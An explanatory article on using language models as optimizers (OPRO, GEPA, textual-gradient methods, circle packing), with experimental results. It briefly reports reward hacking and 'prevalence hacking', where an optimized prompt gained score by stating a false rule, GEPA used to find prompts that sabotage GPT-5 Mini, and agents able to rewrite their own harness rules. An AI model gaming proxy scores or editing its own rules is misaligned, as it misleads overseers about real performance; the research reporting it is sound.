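# Language models as optimizers: improving prompts, programs and strategies from scored attempts

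## What does it mean for a language model to optimize by trial and score?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Optimization is the search for the best option among many, such as the shortest delivery route or the fastest version of a program. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for optimization by showing a model some earlier attempts at a task with their scores, asking for a better attempt, scoring the answer, and repeating the process. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented an early general form of this method, called OPRO, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*.

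The process improves a piece of text outside the model, such as a recipe, a set of instructions, a program or a file of notes, while the model's weights stay the same. An agent, meaning a language model that acts over many steps with tools, can therefore behave differently after the developer has finished training and testing the underlying model.

### Searching without a formula

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google staff tuned a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. They could vary a handful of things, including the amount of sugar (150 to 500 grams), the amount of salt (none to half a teaspoon) and the type of chocolate. No equation relates these choices to how good a cookie tastes, so the team had to bake each batch and ask volunteers to rate it. Software then used the ratings to suggest another recipe, and the project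 went through 144 such trials.

This is black-box optimization, the search for a good solution when one can only submit candidates and see their scores. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the software behind the cookies, defines it as optimizing a function f: X → R with a limited budget of evaluations. Here X is the set of allowed candidates (every recipe within the ranges), R is the real numbers, and f(x) is the score of candidate x. The searcher has no other information about f, including its gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises the score fastest. A system can be a black box without being secret, as long as it is, in the paper's words, "easier to experiment with than to understand". For example, an engineer who wrote every line of a program may still have to run it to learn how fast it is.

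Search algorithms differ in what they do with past scores. Random search ignores them and picks each candidate independently. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a pool of earlier candidates and makes new ones by altering and recombining them. Bayesian optimization, the method used in the cookie project, fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For any untried recipe, the model gives a predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two into a single value, and the algorithm tries the recipe with the highest value.

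### A language model in place of the search algorithm

A language model can also propose the next candidate to try. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a "soft acquisition function". In one pass over the list of past trials, the model implicitly weighs the evidence and produces the next candidate, without a separate statistical model. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the language model to the step in an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidates from old ones, and adds that people usually still design the algorithm around the model.

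The cycle is easy to write down. Let Hₜ be the history after t attempts, that is, the list of pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₜ, yₜ) of attempts and scores. Let m be a description of the task, and let bₜ be the best score so far. Then each round consists of four steps:

```
xₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | m, Hₜ)           propose an attempt
yₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁)                 score it
Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ with (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁)    add it to the history
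bₜ₊₁ = max(bₜ, yₜ₊₁)           update the best score
```

The symbol π stands for the optimizer model, the language model that reads past attempts and proposes the next one. It assigns a probability to every possible text given m and Hₜ, and the sign ~ means that the attempt is drawn at random from those probabilities. The evaluator, which computes f, may be a test suite, a simulator, a proof checker, another model or a person. When the budget runs out, this feedback loop returns the attempt that scored bₜ. Song, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe almost the same loop for black-box optimization in general, but they check that each candidate is admissible before scoring it.

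The best score so far, bₜ, by construction never falls. A chart of it against the number of attempts will slope upward even if the optimizer model does not use the scores, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky one. A better sign of learning is that the average score of new attempts rises as Hₜ grows.

The other feature is m. Song and colleagues point out that even classical black-box algorithms work better with accurate assumptions about f. Designers have had to build these in by hand, whereas a language model has assumptions from its training text. If m mentions grams of sugar in a cookie, the first proposal will probably resemble a published recipe. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues call this kind of problem "grey-box" because the meaning of each quantity is known but their joint effect is hard to predict. The model's prior knowledge is an advantage, but it makes results harder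 to interpret, because it is unclear how much a good proposal owes to the scores.

### Where the improvement is stored

Before each proposal, ordinary software pastes the history into the model's context window. For Anthropic's models, Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can draw on while writing a response, including the response itself. It is a kind of working memory, separate from the training data. The largest windows in these models hold a million tokens, each of which is a word or part of one.

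A frozen model, one whose weights do not change during the loop, can still respond to the scores because its output also depends on its input. For example, π is the same in round 30 as in round 3, but Hₜ is longer. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. One account, which Gómez-Guillén and colleagues adopt, treats it as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the examples narrow down what task the model faces.

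The improvement is stored in the history and the best attempt found, so if both are deleted, the next run starts from nothing. The gain lasts if the agent saves the best attempt to a file and loads it before every later task, even though the model's weights stay frozen. This is inference-time self-improvement, in which an agent makes lasting improvements to its own prompts, memory, tools or code.

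Storing attempts as text has a practical limit. According to Claude Platform Docs, accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills, an effect known as "context rot", and long conversations need compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary. A long optimization run likewise requires choosing which attempts to keep in full, because the optimizer model cannot use a score that the summary left out.

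### Sampling, feedback and training

People often run together three uses of a score: best-of-N sampling, feedback loops and reinforcement learning.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N sampling as drawing N independent responses from the same model to the same prompt, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. The scores are used only to choose among finished responses. This is in effect random search, except that the model already favours plausible answers. Extra responses bring diminishing returns. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of solving the problem and the evaluator recognizes a solution. The chance that at least one of N responses succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is about 65% for ten responses, 88% for twenty and 99% for forty. If a single response has no chance of succeeding, drawing more doesn't help.

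A feedback loop puts the scores into the next prompt, so the chance of success on each attempt depends on Hₜ. That chance may rise above 0.1, but it may also stay there or fall if the early attempts fix the model on a poor idea. The loop is worth using only if the chance rises, so the baseline it must beat is best-of-N with the same number of attempts. The loop is also slower, because each attempt must wait for the previous score, while independent draws can run in parallel.

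Both methods are forms of what *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls test-time scaling, which uses extra computation when the model is in use and does not change its weights. A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of computation. For instance, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives parallel and sequential methods equal computation, set at one, two or four times the amount used for a single answer.

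Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A training algorithm makes outputs that scored well more probable and outputs that scored badly less so, and the new behaviour persists even when the context is empty. It is easy to confuse this with optimizing by trial and score because the same scoring model can be used for both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that best-of-N uses the scoring model to rank responses rather than as a target for training. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce models that then run, with their weights frozen, inside feedback loops, and they can save the record of a loop as training data for a later model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats that last case separately, because the system that earned the scores gains nothing from it while it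 is running.

Niu and colleagues also distinguish methods that change a system's lasting state, which they take to include prompts and external memory, from methods that only use more computation on the current answer. They concede that the boundary is not strict. A feedback loop can be of either kind, depending on whether its results are kept.

### What the loop can change and what it can see

The attempt x can be a number or a list of numbers, as with the cookies, or it can be a prompt, a program, or a strategy for acting in a game or a market. Song and colleagues classify these search spaces partly by how to check that an attempt is valid. Numbers only have to stay within their ranges, and any string of characters is a valid prompt. Free-form code is harder to check, because often the only way to find out whether it works is to compile and run the complete program.

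The candidate can also be the agent's own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, distinguish this kind of optimization from the ordinary loop in which an agent retries and debugs until one task succeeds. In what they call a learning loop, the outcome of any single attempt matters less than what accumulates across tasks. They stress that an engineer has to decide which parts of the system the optimizer model may edit, such as a few functions or the whole codebase. If an agent rewrites its own harness, that decision also determines which of its own rules it can change.

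The evaluator may return only a number, or even less, such as a ranking that shows which of two attempts is better but not by how much. Programs return error messages. The loop in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) reports the type of failure if a candidate is invalid, and otherwise its value, along with the best value so far where that applies. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), on robot control, gives the model images and logs as evidence of where the arm was when the attempt failed. A person or a second model can write criticism. The optimizer model can also write its own in a step known as reflection, explaining why an attempt succeeded or failed before it proposes a change.

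Rich feedback can identify a specific repair, which a score alone can't. But it takes up more of the context window, and a written diagnosis can be wrong. According to Nie and colleagues, whether a loop works can depend, among other decisions, on how many steps of each attempt the engineer shows the model and how many attempts the engineer shows together.

### Exploration, exploitation and the meaning of the score

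Every search has to divide its attempts between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means trying small variations on the best attempt so far, while exploration means trying something different, which risks a bad score but may lead to a better region. Without exploration, a search tends to stop at the first decent answer, but it also needs exploitation to refine what it finds. In Bayesian optimization, a formula called the acquisition function makes this trade-off explicitly. A language model has no such formula, so engineers influence the balance through instructions and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Yang and colleagues use a low temperature for small changes and a high one for larger changes.

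The loop optimizes f, which is usually a stand-in for what people care about, g. We call f the proxy score and g the true objective. For the cookies, f was an average rating. Kochanski and colleagues count that as a limitation of their design, because cayenne pepper divided the tasters and an average doesn't show such a split.

The proxy score can be written as f(x) = g(x) + e(x), where g is the true objective and e is the measurement error. Choosing the highest f favours candidates with a high g or a high e, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one has a large e. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point about best-of-N with a flawed scoring model, where a larger N can worsen reward hacking (raising the proxy score without serving the true objective). The usual check is a held-out test, which is an evaluation not used in the loop.

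### A worked run

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an optimizer model adjusts the sugar and salt in a cookie. Twenty tasters rate each batch from 1 to 7, where 4 means "as good as our usual cookie", and the batch's score is the average rating.

| Attempt | Sugar (g) | Salt (tsp) | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
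| 3 | 200 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 280 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 280 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Less sugar helps in attempt 2, so the model cuts it further in attempt 3 and overshoots. The history H₃ now suggests that the score peaks at a little below 300 grams of sugar. In attempt 4, the model exploits that pattern and also explores by adding salt for the first time. Attempt 5 doubles the salt and scores worse, so the loop returns attempt 4.

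The choice of 280 grams fits the three earlier scores. The salt does not follow from them, since no earlier attempt contained any. A model that has read many cookie recipes might have added it in the first round, without any scores. Suppose twenty new tasters in another city give attempt 4 a score of 4.5. The recipe still beats the usual cookie, but by less than half the margin that the loop recorded.

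## How does the loop work on numbers and prompts?

Yang and colleagues tried OPRO on small mathematical problems, where the candidates are numbers or routes, and on the wording of instructions for another language model. Their 2023 experiments are dated because they used models that are now several generations old, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Later methods mostly keep the same cycle and change one part of it, such as the feedback or the choice of which earlier attempt to build on.

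### One step of OPRO

Each step starts from a text called the meta-prompt. For a search over instructions, it lists the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, from worst to best. It also contains three sample questions with correct answers and a marker showing where the new instruction will go. The rest describes the optimizer model's task, which is to write an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

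Ordinary software sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times, and the answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The evaluator scores all eight, the software updates the list, and the next step begins. All eight proposals are based on the same history, so each step is a small round of best-of-N sampling inside the feedback loop.

Generating a batch of several proposals per step makes the search steadier, because one poor proposal has less influence on later steps. But under a fixed budget, larger batches leave fewer steps in which the model can use new scores. Yang and colleagues compared batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and got the best overall results with 8.

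The search worked best at the default temperature of 1.0. At 0 and 0.5, the optimizer model often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0, it often ignored the earlier attempts, so the scores did not climb steadily. Sorting the earlier attempts from worst to best gave better results than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because models are influenced more by text near the end of a prompt.

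### Fitting a line and planning a route

In the simplest test, the optimizer model had to recover a straight line, y = wx + b, from 50 noisy points. The meta-prompt listed (w, b) pairs, each with a score for how well it fitted the points. It left out the formula for the score, because a model can often use the formula to calculate the answer directly.

Every run started from five random pairs with both numbers between 10 and 20. When the true line had w = 15 and b = 14, inside that region, GPT-4 found it in 4.0 steps on average after trying 17.2 different pairs. When the true line had w = 36 and b = −1, far outside it, GPT-4 needed 50.4 steps and 116.4 different pairs. Google's text-bison needed fewer steps for that line (35.8) but tried more pairs (174.0). GPT-4 made eight proposals per step, or about 400 in the harder case, so most of them must have been repeats or unusable answers.

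The models followed the direction of the scores. For example, if the error fell as the proposals moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to propose (8, 4) next.

The other mathematical test was the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Yang and colleagues generated five problems of each size and used a specialized solver to find the best route for each. The table gives the optimality gap, the percentage by which a route is longer than the best one. Nearest neighbour and farthest insertion are simple rules that build one route without trial and error.

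| Cities | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | Problems GPT-4 solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 5 of 5 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 4 of 5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 2 of 5 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 133.0 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 0 of 5 |

Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and GPT-4 found the shortest in an average of 9.6 steps, or at most 77 proposals, far fewer than blind guessing would need. With 20 cities, however, the farthest insertion heuristic did better than every model. Yang and colleagues did not expect to beat specialized solvers. They note that large problems do not fit in the context window and that on some bumpy functions the model stops making progress halfway.

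### Tests against classical algorithms

Early follow-up studies also found that the models did worse on larger problems. Guo and Tsai (2023), in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to minimize unknown functions of 3 to 48 variables. GPT-3.5 did well with three variables and GPT-4 with three and six, and both got gradually worse as the number of variables increased.

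Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the True Potential*, showed that prior knowledge can easily be mistaken for search. One of their functions was the sphere, the sum of the squares of its inputs, which is lowest when every input is zero. GPT-4 found that point in two dimensions. But zero is also a natural guess, and when the researchers moved the lowest point by a random amount, even a small shift could make GPT-4 miss it. The location of the optimum usually doesn't affect classical algorithms. Extra decimal places in the input sometimes made the results worse, and none of the three models tested found the optimum with 16 variables.

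*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) compared an OPRO-style loop with several classical methods on four standard functions. One of these methods was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves, stretches or shrinks it as scores come in. CMA-ES still performed well with ten variables, while the language model stalled early and fell further behind as variables were added. The survey recommends classical algorithms as the default for purely numerical problems.

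Newer models have narrowed the gap in some settings. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 50 trials per problem and told them only the function's bounds and the results of their past trials. With results averaged over the three models, they beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 two-variable functions assembled at random from elementary ones, but on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems. On a standard benchmark, they won on 26 of 48 problems with two variables and 13 of 48 with five.

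Redko and colleagues attribute this pattern to greedy search. The random functions have many low points, so moving downhill from any reasonable start works well. The physical problems have isolated optima that require exploration to find, and on these the models covered 22% of the search space on average, against 71% for CMA-ES. In a separate test, they showed each model ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when the models were told to behave like a Bayesian optimizer.

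A model can do considerably better if it can calculate before each proposal. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performed when it proposed candidates directly and when it worked as an agent that could write and run Python code. GP-BO is ordinary Bayesian optimization, and TuRBO is a version that concentrates its search around good candidates. Higher scores are better.

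| Problem | Model alone | Model as agent | GP-BO | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.592 |
| Settings for training machine-learning models | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.387 |
| Database settings | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.660 |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.438 |

The agent also beat the direct model in a fifth area, molecular design, by 0.840 to 0.565. In one chip-layout run, it fitted a simple formula to the layouts it had already tried and used the formula to construct a better layout. Ready-made Bayesian optimization tools did not help the agent on average, as its mean score on eight tasks was 0.589 without them and 0.538 with the full set.

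Two features of the scoring favour language models. First, 70% of the score comes from the best result so far, averaged over the whole run, so a good first guess counts heavily. Second, the scoring counts only evaluations of the objective, not the compute used to run the model. That is reasonable when each evaluation is an expensive experiment, but less so when it takes a millisecond.

Much of the agent's advantage came from knowing what the numbers meant. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the tasks and variables in six realistic problems, the agent's mean score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. In another experiment, the agent made the early proposals and TuRBO made the rest. The combination scored 0.570, about the same as the agent working throughout (0.569) and well above TuRBO alone (0.475). A sensible approach is therefore to have the language model find a promising region and then search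 it with a numerical algorithm that needs little compute.

The choice of model mattered less than one might expect from the differences in price. In a comparison of seven models on five tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.584. No model was best on every task.

### Searching for a better instruction

Language models are better suited to optimizing wording than coordinates, and classical algorithms have little to offer for wording. Yang and colleagues' main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. One model writes instructions, and another, the scorer, answers the problems with each instruction in its prompt. An instruction's score is the percentage of problems the scorer answers correctly. To save money, the researchers ran the loop on only 3.5% of the training problems, about 260, and then tested the resulting instructions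 on 1,319 separate problems.

With PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the well-known human-written instruction "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. The best instruction from OPRO, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave 80.2%. This was the highest test score among the instructions found, so selection inflates it slightly, but a difference of eight points on that many problems would rarely arise by chance. The OPRO instruction also beat the human-written one on two other sets of mathematics problems.

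The gain depended on the scorer. PaLM 2-L, which had no training in following instructions, reached only 34.0% accuracy without an instruction. Text-bison, which had such training, reached 65.6% with the best human-written instruction and 68.5% with the best one from OPRO.

Small changes in wording had large and rather arbitrary effects. PaLM 2-L scored 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together" and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". A person could hardly predict this difference, which is a reason to search by trial. A high-scoring instruction also need not contain any insight into arithmetic.

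OPRO overfit, partly fitting its instructions to the training problems. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. In two further runs, the researchers checked accuracy on held-out problems every few steps, and it rose and fell along with training accuracy. The loop's scores were therefore a fair guide to which instruction was better, but they overstated its accuracy. Jain and Chowdhary (2025), in *Local Prompt Optimization*, report a more severe case with a related method, where the score on the development set used for the search sometimes came close to 99%.

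Yang and colleagues also compared the loop with a method close to best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote 50 instructions at once without feedback. None beat the starting instruction, which had a test accuracy of 60.8%, while the loop reached 76.3% with about 40 proposals. On a second task, about understanding sports, the loop reached 84.5% and the single batch reached 80.0%. Hiding the scores while keeping the instructions in order also made the search worse. These results suggest that the feedback helped, although shuffling the true scores among the attempts (a permuted-score control) would be a stricter test.

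The optimizer model has to be capable enough. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that the method was ineffective with small models and relied on a good scorer and carefully handwritten meta-prompts. The finding about small models may not hold for newer ones with richer feedback. In 2025, Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, substantially improved its own prompts with a method called GEPA.

### How GEPA uses written feedback

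OPRO shows the optimizer model that an instruction scored 63, but not which questions the scorer got wrong or why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that this discards most of what the optimizer could learn from an attempt. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts of systems that may call a language model several times, for example to write a search query, summarize the results and compose an answer. Each call is a module with its own prompt.

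GEPA first divides the training examples into a feedback set, from which it draws lessons, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring. The method keeps a pool of candidate systems, which at the start holds only the original, and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one module to improve, taking the modules in turn.
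2. It runs the candidate on a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set and records what each module read and wrote.
3. A feedback function returns a score and a text for each run. The text may be a compiler's error message, a list of instructions that the answer violated, or the documents that a search failed to find.
4. In the reflection step, a language model reads the module's current prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
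5. GEPA runs the changed system on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score improves.
6. If the change passes, GEPA scores the new system on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. The accept test in step 5 takes little compute because it uses only three examples, but a useless change can pass by luck and a useful one can fail. Step 6 is more reliable and uses most of the budget.

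The choice in step 1 is the "Pareto" part. The obvious rule is to build on the candidate with the highest average, but a search can then spend its whole budget on small changes to one decent prompt. GEPA instead looks at each example in the selection set separately and notes which candidates did best on it. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and the selection set three tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
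|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.63 |

GEPA picks A with probability 1/3, because A is the best on one task, and C with probability 2/3, because C is the best on two. A has the lowest average, but whatever it does on task 1 may be worth keeping. GEPA leaves B out of the draw because B is not the best on any task, whereas a search that always builds on the best average would choose B every time. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would still return B, because its average is the best.

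If B had scored 0.8 on task 3, it would have tied with C there and entered the draw. The probabilities would be 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. GEPA also removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the unoptimized system. Always building on the candidate with the best average gave a gain of 6.1 points, and keeping the four best candidates gave 5.1.

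An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that have improved different modules. It raised the average by about a point for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it for Qwen3 8B.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and other prompt optimizers

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and MIPROv2. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to the same question and changes the model's weights to make answers that score above the group's average more probable. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization to choose a combination of instructions and worked examples for the prompt.

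The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. The other two are sets of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Unoptimized | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
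| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, where GRPO's changes to the model's weights worked better than GEPA's changes to the prompt. One possible reason is that a prompt can more easily specify which documents to look for than improve a model's algebra.

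The often-quoted figure of "up to 35 times" fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. That figure excludes the rollouts GEPA ran afterwards without finding a better prompt. Including those, GEPA used 3,936 rollouts on average, about a sixth as many as GRPO.

The methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents that the system had failed to retrieve, while GRPO learned only from a numerical score. This difference is partly the point of the comparison, since reinforcement learning of this kind has no direct way to use written feedback. But it means the result reflects the value of both the richer feedback and the search.

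The comparison on GPT-4.1 Mini is better controlled in this respect, because Agrawal and colleagues gave the same feedback functions to TextGrad and Trace, although neither method supports separate feedback for each module. The unoptimized systems averaged 53.0. Trace raised this to 56.3, MIPROv2 to 58.7, TextGrad to 59.1 and GEPA to 65.2. GEPA led MIPROv2 by 8 points on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so 8 points correspond to two or three questions.

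Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, so the lessons in them were mostly about the tasks rather than specific to one model. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini without Merge cost $86 in total.

The same procedure can make a system worse if someone reverses the score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that kept the task intact but made GPT-5 Mini fail. One prompt it found mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

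### Are "textual gradients" really gradients?

TextGrad belongs to a family of methods that describe written feedback as a gradient. ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023, began this line of work. In ordinary machine learning, a program measures the error L of a model with adjustable numbers θ. It then computes the gradient ∂L/∂θ and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

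```
θ' = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ
```

Here α is the step size. If θ affects the error only through the model's output ŷ, the chain rule of calculus gives ∂L/∂θ as the product of ∂L/∂ŷ and ∂ŷ/∂θ. This lets the program trace an error back through many stages.

The textual version replaces the numbers θ with a prompt and each calculation with a question to a language model. The first question is how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which stands in for ∂L/∂ŷ. The second is how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, which stands in for the chain rule. A final request to rewrite the prompt accordingly stands in for the step, although nothing corresponds exactly to α.

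Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback actually works like a gradient. If it does, feedback based on a wrong answer key should push the prompt in the wrong direction, so in some runs they told the optimizer that a wrong answer was correct. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators.

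Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets. Leaving out the correct answers altogether lowered accuracy on the liar puzzles, but not on the other two datasets. Replacing the chain of questions with a single request for a better prompt made a significant difference only on the liar puzzles, where the chain did better in one of the two set-ups.

The researchers also ran the method for 100 steps on the same 30 training examples. Accuracy on those examples levelled off early, whereas gradient descent would normally keep fitting such a small set more closely. When the answers in the training set were consistently wrong, the resulting prompts did not lead the model to reproduce them.

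Melcer and colleagues think that the prompts mostly pick up general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish. A model can give that advice whether or not the answer key is right. Asking a model to improve the prompt, without showing it any examples, raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. Adding feedback raised it further on arithmetic.

One prompt raised accuracy on the liar puzzles by stating a false rule. The correct answer to these puzzles is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly wrote in its feedback that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the optimizer turned this into a rule that these puzzles always have definite answers. The rule raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". When the feedback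 used the true answers instead, the prompts usually contained softer and more accurate advice, and scored lower.

Testing several new prompts at each step and keeping the best also helped on these puzzles. The benefit seemed to come mainly from the extra chances to find a good prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, since testing a single new prompt before accepting it did not help significantly.

The critique covers only one model, and its main comparisons, with 30 runs each, could reliably detect only large effects. The comparisons with five runs had just a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The experiments also leave out GEPA, whose feedback often contains specific facts such as the names of missing documents, and errors in those facts might do more harm. Still, the results undermine the inference that if a prompt improved, the feedback must have identified what was wrong.

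Melcer and colleagues also note that Yang and colleagues saw improvement over many steps with OPRO, whereas a newer model tends to write a long and fairly complete prompt on the first step, which leaves less for the loop to add.

### From prompts to playbooks

GEPA's prompts can be long and detailed. In the system for HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search only asked for a query, given a question and a summary. The optimized version is about a page long and includes a list of lessons. One is that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, so the second should look for connected topics that the summary mentions. The instructions for GEPA's reflection step call for this kind of content, including specialized facts that may not be available in future.

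Other methods expand the handbook itself. In Agentic Context Engineering, a method from 2025, a language model attempts tasks, draws lessons from the results and stores them as separate entries in a playbook. The software adds or revises individual entries rather than having the model rewrite the whole playbook each time, because repeated rewriting tends to shorten the text and lose useful details.

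Jain and Chowdhary's experiments support making small edits. Their method has the optimizer model mark the few words that need changing before it rewrites anything. Adding this method to three existing prompt optimizers raised accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems by 1.5% on average, usually in fewer steps. The method also brought a 6% improvement to a prompt of about 8,000 tokens that a company was using to choose the right tool for each request. A full rewrite of a prompt that long might fix the instructions for one tool and damage those for another.

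A longer playbook does not always improve results. When Chen and colleagues gave their agent expert advice in addition to the variable names, it helped on some of the six realistic problems and hurt on others, lowering the mean score from 0.595 to 0.569. They then tested artificial problems in which only 4 of 12 variables mattered. Correct advice about both the relevant variables and the shape of the function raised the score from 0.685 to 0.872. When the advice described the shape correctly but named the wrong variables, the score was 0.682, so the advice about shape gave almost no benefit.

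## How does it work on programs?

The evaluator can score a program by running it, timing it and checking its output, whereas to score an instruction for a language model, it has to run another language model with that instruction. If the optimizer model writes a bad program, the program fails or scores poorly, so the loop can tolerate many mistakes as long as the evaluator catches them.

A program can also be far shorter than the solution it produces. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the example of a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. An ordinary search adds or removes one link at a time and often stops at an irregular network that no small change improves. A short program can generate the best network, but many of the irregular ones may have no short program,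 so a search among programs tends to avoid them. Many different programs also generate the best network, which gives the search more ways to find it.

The drawback is that calling a language model takes far longer than adding a link, so the loop can try only a tiny fraction as many candidates. Georgiev and colleagues get around this by having the optimizer model write programs that search for a solution. Each program has a fixed time to run, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best solution it finds. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

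### Packing 26 circles in a square

A standard test problem is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the problem is:

```
maximize    r₁ + r₂ + ... + r₂₆
subject to  rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ distance between centres i and j
            rᵢ ≤ min(xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, 1 − yᵢ)
```

The first condition prevents overlaps and the second keeps each circle inside the square. Once the centres are fixed, a standard method called linear programming finds the best radii. *ExpEvolve* (2026) includes a version in which the program proposes only the centres.

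A simple first program could place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and squeeze a small one into a gap. That gives a total of about 2.541. The evolutionary version of the loop stores this program and its score in a program database, and then repeats five steps:

1. Ordinary software picks a program from the database as the parent, along with a few others as inspiration.
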